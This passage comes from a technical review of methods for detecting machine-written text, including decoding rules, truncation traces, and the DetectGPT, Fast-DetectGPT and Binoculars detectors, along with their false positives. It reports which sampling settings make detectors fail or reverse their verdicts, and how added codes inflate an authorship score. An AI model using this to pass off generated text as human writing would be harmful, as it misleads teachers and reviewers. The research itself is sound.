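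Detectors that work provide better evidence, because the gap between a detector's catch rate and its false positive rate can't exceed TV. Garland (2026) points out in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that an accuracy of $a$ on equal numbers of human and machine texts shows that TV is at least $2a-1$. The 88% accuracy in Kalashnikova and colleagues' study implies a TV of at least 0.76 for that collection, and Binoculars' catch rate of 93.5% at 1% false positives in *ARB* implies at least 0.925. People can supply such evidence too. The majority vote of Russell and colleagues' frequent users was wrong on one article in 300, which puts the estimate for those articles above 0.99. These figures have some sampling error, but they are all far above the range in which the bound makes detection hopeless.

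Short texts are harder to detect. Janga and Zhan ran Binoculars on passages from two small open models, with a threshold set for about 5% false positives at each length. The gap between the catch rate and the measured false positive rate was about 5 percentage points at 10 tokens, 17 at 50 and 52 at 200. The theory of accumulating evidence predicts this increase. The small gap at 10 tokens doesn't put an upper limit on the total variation distance (TV), since a better test may exist.

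### Why nobody can run the ideal test

The likelihood-ratio test requires $h(s)$, the probability that people would write exactly this text, which nobody knows. The probability that a machine would write it is also hard to determine, because the request and the model are usually unknown. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) therefore treats machine text as a mixture from many models. Real detectors approximate the ideal test, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma doesn't show how close they come.

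There is also no single distribution of human writing. A teacher who receives an essay does not know how that student writes, and Garland argues that such variety limits even an ideal detector. In Garland's example, the writing of 10% of students is within a total variation distance (TV) of 0.05 of a model's. Any detector that catches 80% of machine essays, however well engineered, must then flag at least 75% of these students' own essays, or at least 7.5% of all human essays.

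The argument is valid, but Garland chose those numbers for illustration, and measured error rates can put limits on them. By Garland's formula, Binoculars' results in *ARB* mean that no more than about 1.1% of the human writing in that collection could come from people whose distributions were that close to the model's. The share may be higher in other groups, such as students writing short summaries of the same article. The distance between a person's distribution and the model's also depends on the length of the text, so a longer essay or several pieces by the same student would give a detector more evidence.

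Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, prove a more general result that allows for many human writers, dependent tokens and partial editing. They assume that each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. If nobody has edited the machine text, and the model does not write exactly like one of the possible human writers, there is a test whose error rates approach zero as the text gets longer. Suppose the model never makes any token more than 1.25 times as likely as the most similar human writer does. Edits that affect 20% of tokens could then, in the worst case, make the text statistically identical to that writer's, however long it is. Below 20%, a reliable test exists, but running it requires knowing the range of human writers and the amount of editing, information that Li and colleagues acknowledge is generally unavailable.

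### Whether better models are harder to detect

Sadasivan and colleagues expected detection to become harder because they assumed that more advanced models would imitate human text more closely. To test this, they trained small networks on artificial three-token sequences, for which they could calculate TV exactly. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 with human web text, after sorting the vocabulary into five groups so that they could count sequences of groups instead of tokens. In both experiments, TV fell as the models grew. But grouping tokens can lower the measured TV but not raise it, so the GPT-2 figures may be far below the true distances.

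Earlier theory also supports their expectation, at least for base models that sample in proportion to their probabilities. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2020) showed that, at a fixed false positive rate, the best test misses a share of machine texts that shrinks roughly as $e^{-nD}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the text. $D$ is the model's average surprisal per token on human text, minus the inherent unpredictability per token of that text. A model that predicts human writing better has a lower $D$, so a detector needs more text to recognise its output.

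*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* explains why training might push a model in this direction. Any test that separates a model's text from its training data can be used to improve the model, by making the continuations that the test flags less likely. The paper's guarantee against judges of limited size relies on this step. That guarantee may matter little in practice, because the computing time it allows the model grows at least exponentially with the number of tokens the test examines.

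*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) described detection as possible only until models converged on human text. Binoculars' results in 2026 show that detection has not ended yet. Decoding rules and preference training can move a chat system's text away from human text even as its base model gets closer to it. Chakraborty and colleagues similarly noted in 2023 that a model that helps people with moderate English write better would produce text unlike its users' own, and that a detector could recognise the text because of the improvement.

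## How word selection leaves a statistical trace

Even a language model that predicted human writing perfectly could produce detectable text, because the decoding rule changes the model's probabilities before the program picks a token. Many decoding rules exclude unlikely tokens, but people use unlikely words quite often.

### Four decoding rules

Suppose a model has the text "The doctor opened the", and only eight words can come next. The table gives each word's probability according to the model and after each of four common decoding rules is applied.

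| Next word | Model | Top-k, k = 3 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Temperature 0.5 | Floor of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| door | 50% | 61.0% | 55.6% | 79.5% | 50.3% |
| window | 20% | 24.4% | 22.2% | 12.7% | 20.1% |
| letter | 12% | 14.6% | 13.3% | 4.6% | 12.1% |
| file | 8% | 0 | 8.9% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| envelope | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.8% | 5.0% |
| ledger | 3% | 0 | 0 | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| wound | 1.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.07% | 1.5% |
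| banana | 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.008% | 0 |

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. With k = 3, only "door", "window" and "letter" remain. Together they had 82% of the probability, so the program divides each token's probability by 0.82 to bring the total back to 100%.

Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, goes down the list adding up the probabilities until the total reaches p. Here the totals are 50%, 70%, 82% and 90%, so with p = 0.9 it keeps four words. It would keep more if the probability were spread more evenly across words.

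Temperature sampling raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, which makes likely words even more likely. No word becomes impossible, but "wound" drops from 1.5% to about 0.07%. Temperatures above 1 make unlikely words more common.

A probability floor forbids every token below a fixed probability. With a floor of 1%, only "banana" becomes impossible.

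Top-k and top-p exclude "envelope" and "wound" along with "banana", although a writer could easily have meant either of the first two. The floor keeps the sensible words and excludes "banana" only because "banana" has the lowest probability in this example. None of these rules depends on whether a word fits what the writer wants to say.

With real vocabularies, typical settings are a k of around 50, a p of 0.9 or 0.95, or a floor below 0.1%. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) shows how such settings can go wrong. After "Donald", GPT-2 gave "Trump" a probability of 96%, so top-p with p = 0.95 excluded every other word, including the surnames of other Donalds. After "The", the same rule allowed more than ten thousand words, and a fixed floor excluded most of them.

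Hewitt and colleagues therefore proposed a floor that drops when the model is uncertain:

$$\eta=\min\left(\varepsilon,\ \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,e^{-h}\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the usual floor and $h$ is the entropy of the distribution, its average surprise. For $N$ equally likely tokens, $e^{-h}$ is $1/N$. If $N$ is 10,000, each token has a probability of 0.0001, so a fixed floor of 0.0009 would exclude all of them, while the adjusted floor of 0.000003 would keep them.

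### Why developers forbid unlikely tokens

Text sampled without truncation tends to drift off topic, which Hewitt and colleagues attribute to training. Training penalises a model very heavily for giving almost no probability to a token that then appears, so the model learns to put a little probability on nearly everything, including tokens that no writer would use. One such token can lead to more because the model has not seen such mistakes in training, as *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) points out. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token could really occur.

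*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys et al., 2019), which introduced top-p, measured how far different rules move text away from human writing. GPT-2 generated 5,000 passages with each rule and scored their perplexity. Human text had a perplexity of 12.4. Unrestricted sampling gave 22.7, so its text was more surprising than human text, while top-k with k = 40 gave 6.9, so its text was more predictable. Always taking the most probable token gave 1.5, and 74% of those passages got stuck repeating a phrase. Top-p with p = 0.95 came closest to human text, at 13.1.

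Two distributions can have the same average perplexity and still differ. Holtzman and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could separate human from machine text using human ratings and the model's probabilities. Top-k and top-p text scored close to zero, meaning that the classifier could separate it from human text almost perfectly, even though people favoured these sampling rules. This happened because truncation gives most tokens a probability of exactly zero. The researchers had to mix some of the original probabilities back in to get usable scores.

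### Text that convinced people but not software

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) found that classifiers could pick up traces of both unrestricted sampling and the decoding rules meant to improve on it in machine-written news. Later that year, *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) compared people and software on the same kinds of text, and reported that decoding rules that made text more convincing to people could also make it easier for software to detect.

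Ippolito and colleagues generated text with GPT-2 using top-k (k = 40), top-p (p = 0.96) and no truncation. For each method, they paired about 250,000 machine excerpts with as many excerpts of web text similar to GPT-2's training data, so that a classifier could not rely on a difference in genre. They then trained a separate classifier for each method using BERT, a language model built to analyse text. For comparison, they also trained simpler classifiers that used only how often each token occurred.

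The human readers saw the first 16 tokens of an excerpt, guessed its source, and guessed again as the text grew in steps to 192 tokens. Paid online workers stayed at around 50% accuracy, so the main results come from 22 university students who had first discussed ten examples as a group. The table shows accuracy at 192 tokens.

| Decoding rule | BERT classifier | Token counts alone | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
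| Top-k, k = 40 | 88% | 79% | 64% |
| Top-p, p = 0.96 | 81% | 60% | 77% |
| No truncation | 79% | 59% | 71% |

The students had the most trouble detecting top-k text, although it was the easiest for the classifiers. Word frequency explains much of this difference, since token counts alone were enough to detect top-k text with 79% accuracy. Top-k uses common words too often, which a program can measure but readers hardly notice. The students more often caught errors of meaning, such as a passage that called Atlanta the information hub of the nation's capital, and truncation makes such errors less likely.

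The evidence for a general trade-off is weaker than the evidence about top-k. Top-p text was no harder for the students to detect than untruncated text, and slightly easier for the classifier. The students' figures rest on only 74 to 87 judgments of machine text per rule. By a rough calculation, the gap between top-k and top-p is about 2.5 standard errors, but the gap between top-k and no truncation is only about 1.3. Ippolito and colleagues suggest that top-p would need a much lower p to convince people, and that its text would then have the same statistical oddities as top-k text.

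People and classifiers both did better on longer excerpts. When no opening word was supplied, the classifiers' accuracy on top-p and untruncated text rose from about 55% on the shortest excerpts to about 81% at 192 tokens. Their accuracy on top-k text was more than 80% at just 16 tokens, partly because the first token of a top-k text with no opening word is always one of the same 40. Supplying a single human-written word cut accuracy on two-token excerpts from about 90% to 65%.

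The classifiers had learned the traces of particular word-selection rules, and this did not always help them detect text produced by other rules. A classifier trained on top-k text was right only 44% of the time on a mix of human and untruncated text, which is worse than guessing. The one trained on top-p text was right 78% to 81% of the time, whether the machine text was top-k, top-p or untruncated.

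### How often people choose forbidden words

Ippolito and colleagues showed that truncation leaves a trace but did not measure how many human word choices it makes impossible. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, measured this directly. They ran human texts through a model and checked, at each position, whether the decoding rule would have allowed the token that the writer actually used. The exclusion rate is the share of tokens it would have forbidden:

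$$R=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[x_t\notin A_t\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the writer's token at position $t$, $A_t$ is the set of tokens the rule allows there, and the bracket equals 1 when the token is outside the set and 0 otherwise. If a writer continued the example sentence with "envelope", that word would count as an exclusion under top-k and top-p but not under the floor.

The team applied this to 5,261 English texts and five open models, from GPT2-XL (2019) to Llama 3 and Falcon 2 (2024).

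| Decoding rule | Fiction | News | Wikipedia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.1% | 15.7% | 20.4% | 18.1% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.0% | 6.5% | 9.9% | 8.1% |
| Top-p, p = 0.6 | 28.1% | 28.5% | 29.6% | 28.7% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 7.4% | 8.7% | 7.9% | 8.0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 3.5% | 4.5% | 3.7% | 3.9% |

Human writing is mostly predictable, with occasional unlikely words. About half of the tokens in human text were the ones a language model ranked most probable, but 4% to 7%, depending on the genre, ranked below the top 100.

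Even if a model's probabilities matched human writing exactly, top-p with p = 0.9 would still exclude up to 10% of human tokens, because it removes up to that share of the probability. The measured exclusion rates were close to the share that each rule removed. A better model would therefore not eliminate these exclusions as long as developers kept the same p. With top-k, a model that makes more confident predictions can exclude fewer human tokens, and exclusion rates fell as model size increased among three GPT-2 models.

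The share of probability removed is also the total variation distance between the next-token distributions before and after truncation. In the example, top-p moves 10% of the probability from four forbidden words to the four allowed ones. This leaves an unusually strong cue. Text produced under the rule never contains a forbidden token, so someone who knew the model, the request and the rule could exclude that source after finding just one. At an exclusion rate of 8%, a human passage of 200 tokens contains 16 forbidden tokens on average. If exclusions were independent, fewer than one such passage in ten million would contain none. Exclusions are not independent, and a detector rarely has all that information, but the calculation shows how much evidence truncation can leave.

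Truncation excludes content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, names and numbers), which carry most of a text's meaning, more often than function words such as "the" and "of". In a separate analysis of 600 passages with the three GPT-2 models, Garcés Arias and colleagues found that top-k with k = 10 excluded 42.4% of tokens in content words and 12.0% of tokens in function words. With k = 50, the rates were 24.4% and 2.7%. At k = 10, the rates for adverbs, verbs and adjectives were all above 50%, while the rate for nouns was 35%. The analysis did not control for how rare each word is, so part of the difference may arise because individual content words are less common.

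Commercial systems also show traces of missing words. In *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023), Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues repeatedly asked an early version of ChatGPT to roll a twenty-sided die. Only 14 of the 20 numbers appeared in the 115 samples they report, while a fair die rolled that many times would produce all 20 about 95% of the time. From this and three similar requests, they estimated that ChatGPT used top-p with p at about 0.81. They could not confirm this, and the model's own probabilities may have been uneven before any truncation. In *Reverse Engineering Configurations of Neural Text Generation Models* (2020), Tay, Bahri and colleagues found that even ordinary generated text is enough to infer the decoding settings.

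### Detection from two measurements

To test whether these differences make text detectable, Garcés Arias and colleagues generated 1,862,394 texts with six open models and 59 decoding settings. They gave simple classifiers only two measurements of each text: its average log-likelihood according to a separate model, and its lexical diversity, based on the share of two-, three- and four-word sequences that were not repeats. The mean AUROC across all combinations of model, genre and setting was about 0.97.

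That average includes many texts that few people would want to use. Of the 59 settings, 35 used contrastive search, a rule that penalises repetition, and six used beam search, which looks for highly probable passages and often repeats itself. The averages for the more usual top-p and top-k settings were still high, at 0.956 and 0.948. Some individual combinations had an AUROC as low as 0.53, barely better than guessing. The classifiers could also flag a text for being repetitive or incoherent, and their scores had almost no correlation with human ratings of quality.

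The traces were similar across models. A classifier trained only on GPT2-XL's output reached a mean AUROC of 0.949 on five later models, compared with 0.950 for classifiers trained on each of those models. This is consistent with the earlier failures to transfer in Ippolito and colleagues' BERT experiment, which occurred when the decoding rule changed but the model stayed the same. The GPT2-XL classifier was trained on many decoding rules, so only the model was new.

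If exclusion causes detectability, a rule that excludes fewer human tokens should produce text that is harder to detect. This held for top-p, where AUROC fell from 0.978 at p = 0.6 to 0.935 at p = 0.95. For top-k, AUROC fell from 0.988 at k = 1 to 0.924 at k = 15, then rose to 0.955 at k = 50 even though the exclusion rate kept falling. The software's default settings may have added further truncation in these runs, which would complicate the comparison.

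A probability floor of 0.0003 excluded 4.2% of human tokens on average across the five open models, compared with 8.8% for top-p with p = 0.9. If exclusion makes text detectable, text generated with the floor should be harder to detect. A cleaner test applied each rule on its own to two models, with mixed results. With Qwen2-7B, switching from top-p to the floor lowered AUROC by 0.14 to 0.16, as predicted. With GPT2-XL, AUROC rose by 0.01 for one classifier and fell by 0.11 for another. Exclusion therefore seems to be one cause of detectability, but it does not reliably predict the effect for every model and classifier.

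Nobody rated the quality of the texts from this test. In Hewitt and colleagues' earlier study, readers preferred the adjusted floor to top-p for long documents, by 53% to 40%. Reanalysis does not always confirm such advantages. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) re-examined the data behind similar claims for min-p, a newer truncation rule, and found it largely indistinguishable from other rules.

All of the models in the blind-spot study are well behind current ones, and the texts were English passages of at most 256 tokens from three genres. The fiction and Wikipedia texts were probably in the models' training data, which may have made them look more predictable and lowered the exclusion rates. Text from the only two proprietary systems, GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, was easy to detect, with an AUROC above 0.98, but the researchers could not control how those systems chose tokens. Both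 had also been through preference training, so truncation may explain only part of that result.

### How settings change a detector's accuracy

A detector's published accuracy usually applies to text generated with particular settings. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) took 2,000 human texts from eleven domains and had Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, respond to the matching prompts under 37 settings. They then tested several detectors, including Binoculars.

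Binoculars was mostly very good at detecting text generated with truncation, with an AUROC of 0.97 for top-p sampling at p = 0.9 and 0.99 for top-k sampling at k = 10. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 at k = 1,000, which excludes few of the tokens a person would use. This fits the idea that truncation makes text more predictable and so easier to detect.

Temperature had a much more sudden effect. When it rose from 0.9 to 1.1, Binoculars' AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.02. An AUROC this close to zero means that the detector still separated the two kinds of text but almost always ranked them the wrong way round. Binoculars treats surprising text as human, and the average perplexity of the machine texts had jumped from 11 to 612, compared with 14 for the human texts. Higher temperatures soon produced nonsense. A mild penalty on repeated words also reversed Binoculars' scores. Dubois and colleagues note that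 a second threshold, for text that is too surprising, would fix this problem for Binoculars. For Fast-DetectGPT, a similar detector, the penalty made the scores of human and machine texts overlap almost completely.

Classifiers trained on labelled examples were more accurate if their training covered enough settings. One trained on a mixture of all the settings had at least 95% accuracy on each of them. But when the researchers replaced the human test texts with news articles from a different source, its average accuracy fell to 72%. The classifier worked across many ways of generating machine text, but it depended heavily on the particular human texts in its training data.

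## Detectors that use a language model's probabilities

Decoding favours probable tokens, so a detector can look for machine text by running a passage through a language model and checking how probable its tokens are. Researchers call such detectors zero-shot because they need no training on labelled examples of machine writing. The main methods differ in what they compare the passage's log-likelihood with.

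### Average log-likelihood and token ranks

The simplest detector computes a passage's average log-likelihood per token and flags it if the average is above a threshold. In *DetectGPT*, Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested this on text from five open models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.83 for news, 0.82 for Wikipedia paragraphs and 0.95 for stories.

A detector can also use each token's rank, its place in the model's list from most to least probable. Rank depends less than probability does on how many words would fit. A token with a probability of 5% may rank first where many words would fit, or second where one word is almost certain.

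*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) presents a tool that shows readers these ranks by colouring each word. A word is green if it is among the model's top 10 predictions, yellow if it is in the top 100, red if it is in the top 1,000, and purple otherwise. In a test with 150 human and 150 machine texts, a classifier that used only the share of words in each colour had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for one that used average probability. Human texts contained words from outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as machine texts did.

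The colours also helped people. Thirty-five students identified the source of short texts with 54% accuracy unaided and 72% with the tool. All did the unaided round first, so practice may explain part of the gain. Most of the machine texts came from GPT-2 at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely words more frequent and so suits a tool that looks for them.

Both methods can misclassify human writing because some subjects and genres are more predictable than others, whoever is writing. A threshold that works for poems may flag many human-written recipes as AI-written.

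### DetectGPT: comparison with altered copies

DetectGPT reduces this problem by comparing a passage with slightly altered copies of itself, which have the same subject and genre. T5, a model that fills gaps in text, replaces pairs of neighbouring words until it has rewritten about 15% of the passage. The detector makes about 100 such copies and computes

$$d(x)=\log p(x)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p(\tilde{x}_j)$$

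Here $x$ is the passage, $\tilde{x}_1,\dots,\tilde{x}_k$ are the copies, and $p$ is the probability the scoring model assigns to a text. The detector then divides $d(x)$ by the standard deviation of the copies' log-likelihoods and flags the passage if the result is high.

Machine text is already probable under the model, so most changes make it less probable. People choose words without regard to the model's probabilities, so a change to human text may raise or lower its probability. Mitchell and colleagues call this pattern curvature because machine text tends to lie near a local peak of the model's log-likelihood. On news articles, DetectGPT averaged an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.87 for the best earlier method they tested.

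Those results came from scoring each text with the model that had written it. This is often impossible, because the model is unknown or its developer does not release its probabilities. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports that when a different model did the scoring, DetectGPT's AUROC was only 0.82 on text from ChatGPT and 0.62 on text from GPT-4. Plain average log-likelihood did better on both, at 0.94 and 0.82. DetectGPT is also slow, since the model has to score every copy.

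### Fast-DetectGPT: comparison with the model's alternatives

To score a passage, a language model computes a probability for every possible token at every position. Fast-DetectGPT uses these alternatives instead of rewritten copies. In its simplest version, with a single model, the score is

$$d(x)=\frac{\log p(x)-\tilde{\mu}}{\tilde{\sigma}},\qquad \tilde{\mu}=\sum_i\sum_v p(v\mid x_{<i})\log p(v\mid x_{<i})$$

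where $x_{<i}$ is the text before position $i$ and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The quantity $\tilde{\mu}$ is the average log-likelihood the passage would have if a program redrew each token from the model's probabilities, leaving the text before it unchanged. The standard deviation of the log-likelihood under such redrawing is $\tilde{\sigma}$.

In the earlier example, "The doctor opened the" has eight possible next words. The natural logarithm of the probability is −0.69 for "door" and −3.00 for "envelope". The average over all eight words, weighted by their probabilities, is −1.47, and the standard deviation is 0.93. Choosing words by top-p with p = 0.9 raises the average to −1.25, which is 0.22 higher per token. Over 200 similar positions, this difference adds up to 44, while the standard deviation of the total grows only to about 13, which gives a score of 3.3.

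Bao and colleagues found that machine texts typically scored around 3 and human texts close to 0. But a text sampled exactly in proportion to the scoring model's probabilities would also score 0 on average. So the method detects text that something, such as truncation or further training, has made more predictable than such a sample, rather than machine authorship as such.

In one comparison, Fast-DetectGPT took 233 seconds on a task that took DetectGPT about 22 hours. It was also more accurate on text that the scoring models had not written, with an AUROC of 0.96 for ChatGPT's text and 0.91 for GPT-4's. It caught 87% of ChatGPT's stories at a 1% false positive rate. Bao and colleagues report that catching 89% of GPT-4's stories required a false positive rate of nearly 10%.

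### Binoculars: a ratio of two perplexities

Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, use two closely related models that share a vocabulary. The score is

$$B(x)=\frac{-\sum_i \log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})}{-\sum_i\sum_v q(v\mid x_{<i})\log p(v\mid x_{<i})}$$

The numerator measures how improbable the passage's actual tokens are under the first model, $p$. The denominator measures how improbable tokens drawn from the second model, $q$, would be under $p$ at the same positions. Divided by the number of tokens, the numerator is the log-perplexity and the denominator is the logarithm of what Hans and colleagues call the cross-perplexity. In the standard version, $q$ is Falcon-7B, a base model, and $p$ is the same model after training on instructions. Human text scores about 1 on average, and Binoculars flags anything below 0.901.

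The ratio is meant to correct for the prompt, which a detector normally can't see. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer is unsurprising given the request but looks very odd without it. The table compares the answer with three human texts from their paper.

| Text | Log-perplexity | Log cross-perplexity | Ratio | Binoculars' verdict |
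|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on the capybara | 2.20 | about 3.0 | 0.73 | Machine |
| Bob Dylan, "Blowin' in the Wind" | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.92 | Human |
| *A Tale of Two Cities*, first chapter | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.99 | Human |
| US Constitution | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.76 | Machine |

A detector based on perplexity alone would need a log-perplexity threshold above 2.20 to catch GPT-4's capybara passage, but that threshold would also flag Dylan's song, whose log-perplexity is only half as high. The ratio separates the two because it compares how surprising each text is with how surprising a model's words would be in the same context. GPT-4's words were 27% less surprising than words drawn from the second model would have been, while Dylan's were only 8% less surprising. The ratio also adjusts for text that the prompt makes very predictable. If the prompt is "1, 2, 3," and the answer is "4, 5, 6", both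 the numerator and the denominator are small.

The correction is imperfect. The first appearance of "capybara" raises the numerator but not the denominator, because the second model also gave the word a low probability. The ratio still helps over a whole passage because later predictions are based on text that includes the word.

The two models also need to make similar predictions for the text. Dubois and colleagues found that, across their 37 decoding settings, Binoculars' AUROC fell as the two models' predictions diverged (a correlation of −0.85). The pattern was almost the same for Fast-DetectGPT. The texts' perplexity predicted detection less well (a correlation of −0.46 for Binoculars), which suggests that the ratio removes part of the problem with raw perplexity.

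### Burstiness

An average over a whole passage doesn't show whether its surprising words are spread evenly or clustered. Burstiness is a loosely used term for this unevenness, and one way to measure it is to divide the standard deviation of the sentences' perplexities by their mean. Suppose the four sentences in one text have perplexities of 10, 12, 11 and 11, and those in another have 4, 25, 8 and 7. Both texts average 11, but the ratio is 0.06 for the first and 0.75 for the second. Detectors that use burstiness treat the more even text as more likely to be machine-written.

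Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, gave a trained classifier more than 60 measurements of each text, and this ratio was one of the two most useful. The texts were answers to questions, written by people and by ChatGPT or Mistral-7B. In a text of only a few sentences, however, one odd sentence can change the ratio a lot, and people also write evenly in some genres.

### Accuracy at low false positive rates

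Hans and colleagues reported how many machine texts Binoculars detected at fixed false positive rates. The table shows their results for ChatGPT's texts, with the perplexity of a single Falcon model for comparison.

| Collection | Perplexity alone, 0.01% false positives | Perplexity alone, 1% | Binoculars, 0.01% | Binoculars, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 86% | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| News | 65% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
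| Student essays | 78% | 88% | 98% | 99% |

Perplexity alone had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on all three collections, so comparing AUROCs would have missed most of Binoculars' advantage. The figures for a 0.01% false positive rate are less precise than they look, because the news collection had 2,500 human articles and 0.01% of that is a quarter of an article. The detector flagged none of them as AI-written, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.12%.

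Results for GPT-4 were inconsistent. Binoculars caught 90% of GPT-4's answers in an existing collection, but only 54 of the 129 that Hans and colleagues generated in March 2024 with requests from the same collection. A change in GPT-4 between the two sets could explain the difference. Binoculars caught 125 of 129 answers from Gemini 1.0 Pro.

In Perrone and Romano's 2026 test, Binoculars caught 93.5% of AI-written text with a 1% false positive rate. This is still the most useful recent figure, since other recent tests report mainly AUROC and use small or older models. Baidya and colleagues' perplexity detectors had an AUROC of about 0.91 on text from ChatGPT and Mistral-7B. In Dubois and colleagues' tests on text generated with top-p sampling (p = 0.9), Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.89 and Binoculars had 0.97.

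A detector with these AUROC values can still miss many machine texts. If the scores of human and machine texts both followed normal curves with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.97 would catch roughly 65% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate, and one with an AUROC of 0.89 would catch only 28%. Dubois and colleagues also made the task easier than usual by including the model that had written the texts among the scoring models. Binoculars still worked well in at least one test in 2026, but its catch rate on text from the strongest current models is uncertain.

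### Human texts that look machine-written

A famous text may appear many times in a model's training data, so the model may assign it a very high probability. Hans and colleagues ran Binoculars on 11 well-known human texts, and it flagged three as machine-written: the US Constitution, Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech and a passage from the series *Cosmos*. They argue that this can be acceptable, because a language model could easily produce these texts too. Their argument is reasonable for someone looking for copied material, but someone who wants to know whether a person wrote the text would get the wrong answer.

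Formulaic writing causes a similar problem without any copying, because its conventions leave the writer fewer choices. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which literature reviews were especially prone to false positives. It also cites work on medical informatics in which detection software wrongly flagged up to about 8% of human-written manuscripts for some types of journal.

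Detectors can also classify text as human when no person would write it. Binoculars, which treats high scores as a sign of human writing, gave random sequences of tokens an average score of about 1.35, well above the average for human text.

### The dispute over second-language writers

The best-known evidence of bias comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). Seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers, but only about 5% of 88 essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. Of the 91 test essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

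The two groups differed in age and task as well as language, so Liang and colleagues also had ChatGPT reword the essays. When it simplified the vocabulary of the American essays to resemble a non-native speaker's, the false positive rate rose from 5% to 57%. When it made the opposite change to the test essays, they were flagged less often, so ChatGPT's involvement alone does not explain the rise. A limited vocabulary therefore seems to have been one cause of the false positives. But the samples were small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2.

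Hans and colleagues found no such problem with Binoculars. It correctly classified 99.67% of essays from a website for learners of English, and was just as accurate on versions with corrected grammar. Both versions came from the same writers, so the test shows that correcting grammar made little difference. It doesn't show whether Binoculars is equally accurate for native and non-native writers.

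Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran a much larger test in *Style as a Confound*. An academic editing service supplied 135,389 pairs of documents from 2018 to 2025, each pairing a non-native speaker's manuscript with a version edited by native speakers. The table shows false positive rates for documents from before 2023, when almost none would have involved ChatGPT.

| Detector | Original manuscripts | After editing |
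|---|---|---|
| Average log-likelihood | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| GLTR | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

False-positive rates near 100% mean the detectors' default thresholds were useless for these manuscripts. They do not show a bias against second-language writers, because there was no comparison group of native writers. If non-native wording were the main cause of the false positives, editing by native speakers should have reduced them, but Fast-DetectGPT's rate rose. Park and colleagues conclude that detectors respond to style even when the author and content stay the same. One of the three researchers works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

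Text length may matter too. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words. Turnitin was assessing its own product, but the result fits the theory that short texts give a detector less evidence.

The bias against second-language writers that Liang and colleagues found does not apply to every detector. Detectors based on raw perplexity are the most prone to it, while Binoculars wrongly flagged almost no human text in two tests of second-language writing. Those tests measured errors only on human text, so a detector that flags almost nothing would also do well on them. Binoculars is unlikely to be such a detector, because it caught a high share of AI text in other tests, but those tests used other kinds of text.

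### What a likelihood score does not measure

Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, examined a score that aims to measure how much a person contributed to a text written with a model. The score compares the text's total surprise with and without the person's prompt:

$$\phi(x,y)=1-\frac{I(y\mid x)}{I(y)}$$

Here $I(y)$ is the negative log-likelihood of the text $y$ on its own, and $I(y\mid x)$ is its negative log-likelihood when the scoring model is also given the prompt $x$. If the prompt reduces the negative log-likelihood from 100 to 40, the score is 0.6, which supposedly means that the person contributed 60% of the text.

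Amin and colleagues added a line of eight meaningless codes and measurements to model-written news articles. They scored each article twice, once with a prompt that contained the same codes and once with a prompt that did not. Including the codes in the prompt raised the average score by 32 to 51 percentage points, depending on the model. The score rose for all 2,100 combinations of article and model.

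The codes have such a large effect because the score is an average weighted by surprise, regardless of how much each part matters to the article. Suppose an article without the codes has a total surprise of 400 and a score of 0.40, and the codes add 100 of surprise with a score of 0.95. The codes then have a fifth of the weight, and the overall score rises to 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51.

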